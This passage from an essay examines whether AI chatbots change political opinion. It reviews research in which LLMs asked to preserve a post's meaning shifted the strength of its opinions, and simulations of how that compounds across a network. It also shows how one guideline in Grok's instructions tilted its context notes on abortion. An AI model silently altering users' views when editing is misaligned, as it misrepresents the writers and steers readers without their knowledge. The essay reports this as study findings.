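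The studies that do follow people over time test specially designed chatbots. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had a recruitment target of 1,200 Democrats. Some spent five minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican about environmental policy, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also included a follow-up survey after conversations with a chatbot. Both titles report a reduction in hostility or polarization. But the researchers chose the topic and the chatbot's role, and few people would ask ChatGPT to play a typical member of the other party.

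People who choose what to ask may also not trust the answer. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, as did younger people and those who knew ChatGPT better. Those who did not accept the consensus had the most to learn and were less inclined to believe ChatGPT, but they may still have learned something, as many conspiracy believers did in the debunking experiments.

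*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people will go on reading little political news. Few people ask chatbots about politics. If chatbots moved the views of 10 percent of adults by 3 points, the national average would move by only 0.3 points. The effect could be larger on health or personal finance, where people have practical reasons to ask and to get the right answer.

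### When AI edits what people write

People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still use one to improve a post, and readers will then see the edited version. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether this editing changes the opinion the writer expressed. They gave nine LLMs from five families human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics and asked for a social media post that preserved the original voice and meaning. Text classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

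The models shifted the opinions anyway. For example, a mild remark that AI "might be a useful tool" in education could turn into an enthusiastic call to embrace it. The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, because the researchers expected users to notice and reject them. The remaining edits changed how strongly an opinion was expressed, and a busy person might accept them.

Different companies' models mostly shifted texts in the same direction. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) say that the models tended to shift texts toward support for gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. This supports Matthews's idea that LLMs converge, but not that they converge on expert opinion, since no body of experts has settled whether atheism is correct. One model, Google's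 Gemma 3, shifted posts in favor of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to make text more positive.

Asking a model for its opinions doesn't reliably reveal how it will edit other people's posts. The correlation between the models' stated opinions and their edits was only 0.41. The models expressed favorable views of atheism when asked directly, for example, but made people's posts less favorable to it. A test like Burn-Murdoch's could therefore miss influence through editing.

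Tsirtsis and colleagues then modeled how small edits might add up across a social network. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion others appear to hold

Here λ measures how stubborn the person is. The AI changes the opinions that others appear to hold. Suppose the average opinion is 50 on a 100-point scale, everyone uses the AI, and it moves each post a tenth of the way toward 70. The first round of edits moves the average post by 2 points. Readers adjust their opinions slightly and write new posts, which the AI edits again. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion eventually settles 3.8 points higher than it would without AI. If λ is 0.1, it settles 9.5 points higher.

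In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift in users' opinions was up to 8.9 times as large as the AI's initial effect. The simulated users adjust their opinions to one another's for 100 rounds and take every edited post at face value, while real readers may discount a post that sounds like AI. The edits themselves are well documented, but nobody has shown that they moved opinions in an actual online community.

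### Who controls the tilt

Noah Smith is reassured that Grok's fact-checks correct Republicans more often than Democrats, despite Elon Musk's efforts to make the model less "woke". He concludes that companies find it hard to give an LLM their own politics. But Burn-Murdoch found that Grok was the only chatbot in his analysis to lean right, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a single line of instructions can have a large effect.

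They recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, using the instructions X has published. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 statements. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the statements supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4 percent opposed it.

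The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from a guideline that told Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, they could no longer detect a bias. The sample was only 78 posts on a single issue, but the experiment identifies a cause, which a survey of chatbots' opinions cannot do. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so this effect would have been hard to predict from reading it.

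Cruder interference is easier to notice. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them, which made outside tests like this one possible. Users can't see the instructions of most other chatbots, and published instructions don't reveal what a company did during training.

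Governments can also put pressure on companies. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require their output to uphold "core socialist values". Yet DeepSeek, a Chinese model, looked much like GPT and Gemini in Burn-Murdoch's analysis. A chatbot can be fair on most subjects but biased on the few its government cares about. Burn-Murdoch took his topics from a survey about American politics, so his analysis would not show how a Chinese model answers questions about Taiwan or the Communist Party.

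In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, but officials who decide which answers count as neutral gain some influence over any company that wants federal contracts.

AI companies' safety frameworks deal mainly with more extreme dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe dangers from its models. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing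 severe harm.

Neither approach is well suited to a slight bias across millions of ordinary answers, where no single conversation does serious harm. European law has a similar gap, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues. The AI Act places strict duties on systems intended to influence elections, but a tool for improving posts isn't intended to do that, even if it shifts opinion. Developers can do a good deal voluntarily, as GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories showed, but the same control would let an owner steer answers away from the truth.

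### When the experts are wrong

A chatbot that reported expert opinion perfectly would still be only as accurate as the experts. Network television spread a consensus too. CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Matthews notes that Smith could say the same things a few years later without trouble. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that the television consensus, which relied heavily on official sources, helped the government wage a war based on lies.

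Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that LLMs might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. But he argues that most people would otherwise get their information from social media or partisan commentators, not from a source better than experts. This is a good reason to expect LLMs to improve opinion on questions where experts are right, such as whether vaccines cause autism, but not on questions where experts are wrong.

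Chatbots can also make it easier to question an individual expert. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will weaken experts' authority. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and treated his credentials as an answer to criticism. A patient with a chatbot can now ask what the clinical trials found. There were few good trials in March 2020, so a chatbot could have told a patient little more than that the evidence was weak. That would still have been more accurate than Raoult's confident claims.

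An accurate consensus can also go out of date. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Shelly Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for the best business books he had read recently. He sent her a list from Claude that began with Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, a 2005 celebration of globalization. LLMs learn from a large body of older writing, in which an idea popular for decades takes up more space than recent work challenging it.

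A group can also become less accurate when everyone consults the same source. Suppose five friends vote on a factual question. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, because at least three friends have to be wrong for the vote to go wrong. Now suppose all five ask the same chatbot, which is right 80 percent of the time, and repeat its answer. Each friend is now right more often, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84 percent to 80.

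Using different chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes. If five chatbots were each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But Smith cites research showing that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and the models in the Oxford study mostly shifted posts in the same direction. The example of the friends also assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they all watch the same news channel or follow the same influencers, a chatbot that is right more often may be a clear improvement.

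Experts are less likely to share a mistake for long if some of them keep testing the consensus. Testing it becomes harder if they also rely on the same few models to decide what to read and which ideas to pursue. Their conclusions then become training text for later models, which could repeat an error back to them as apparently independent confirmation.
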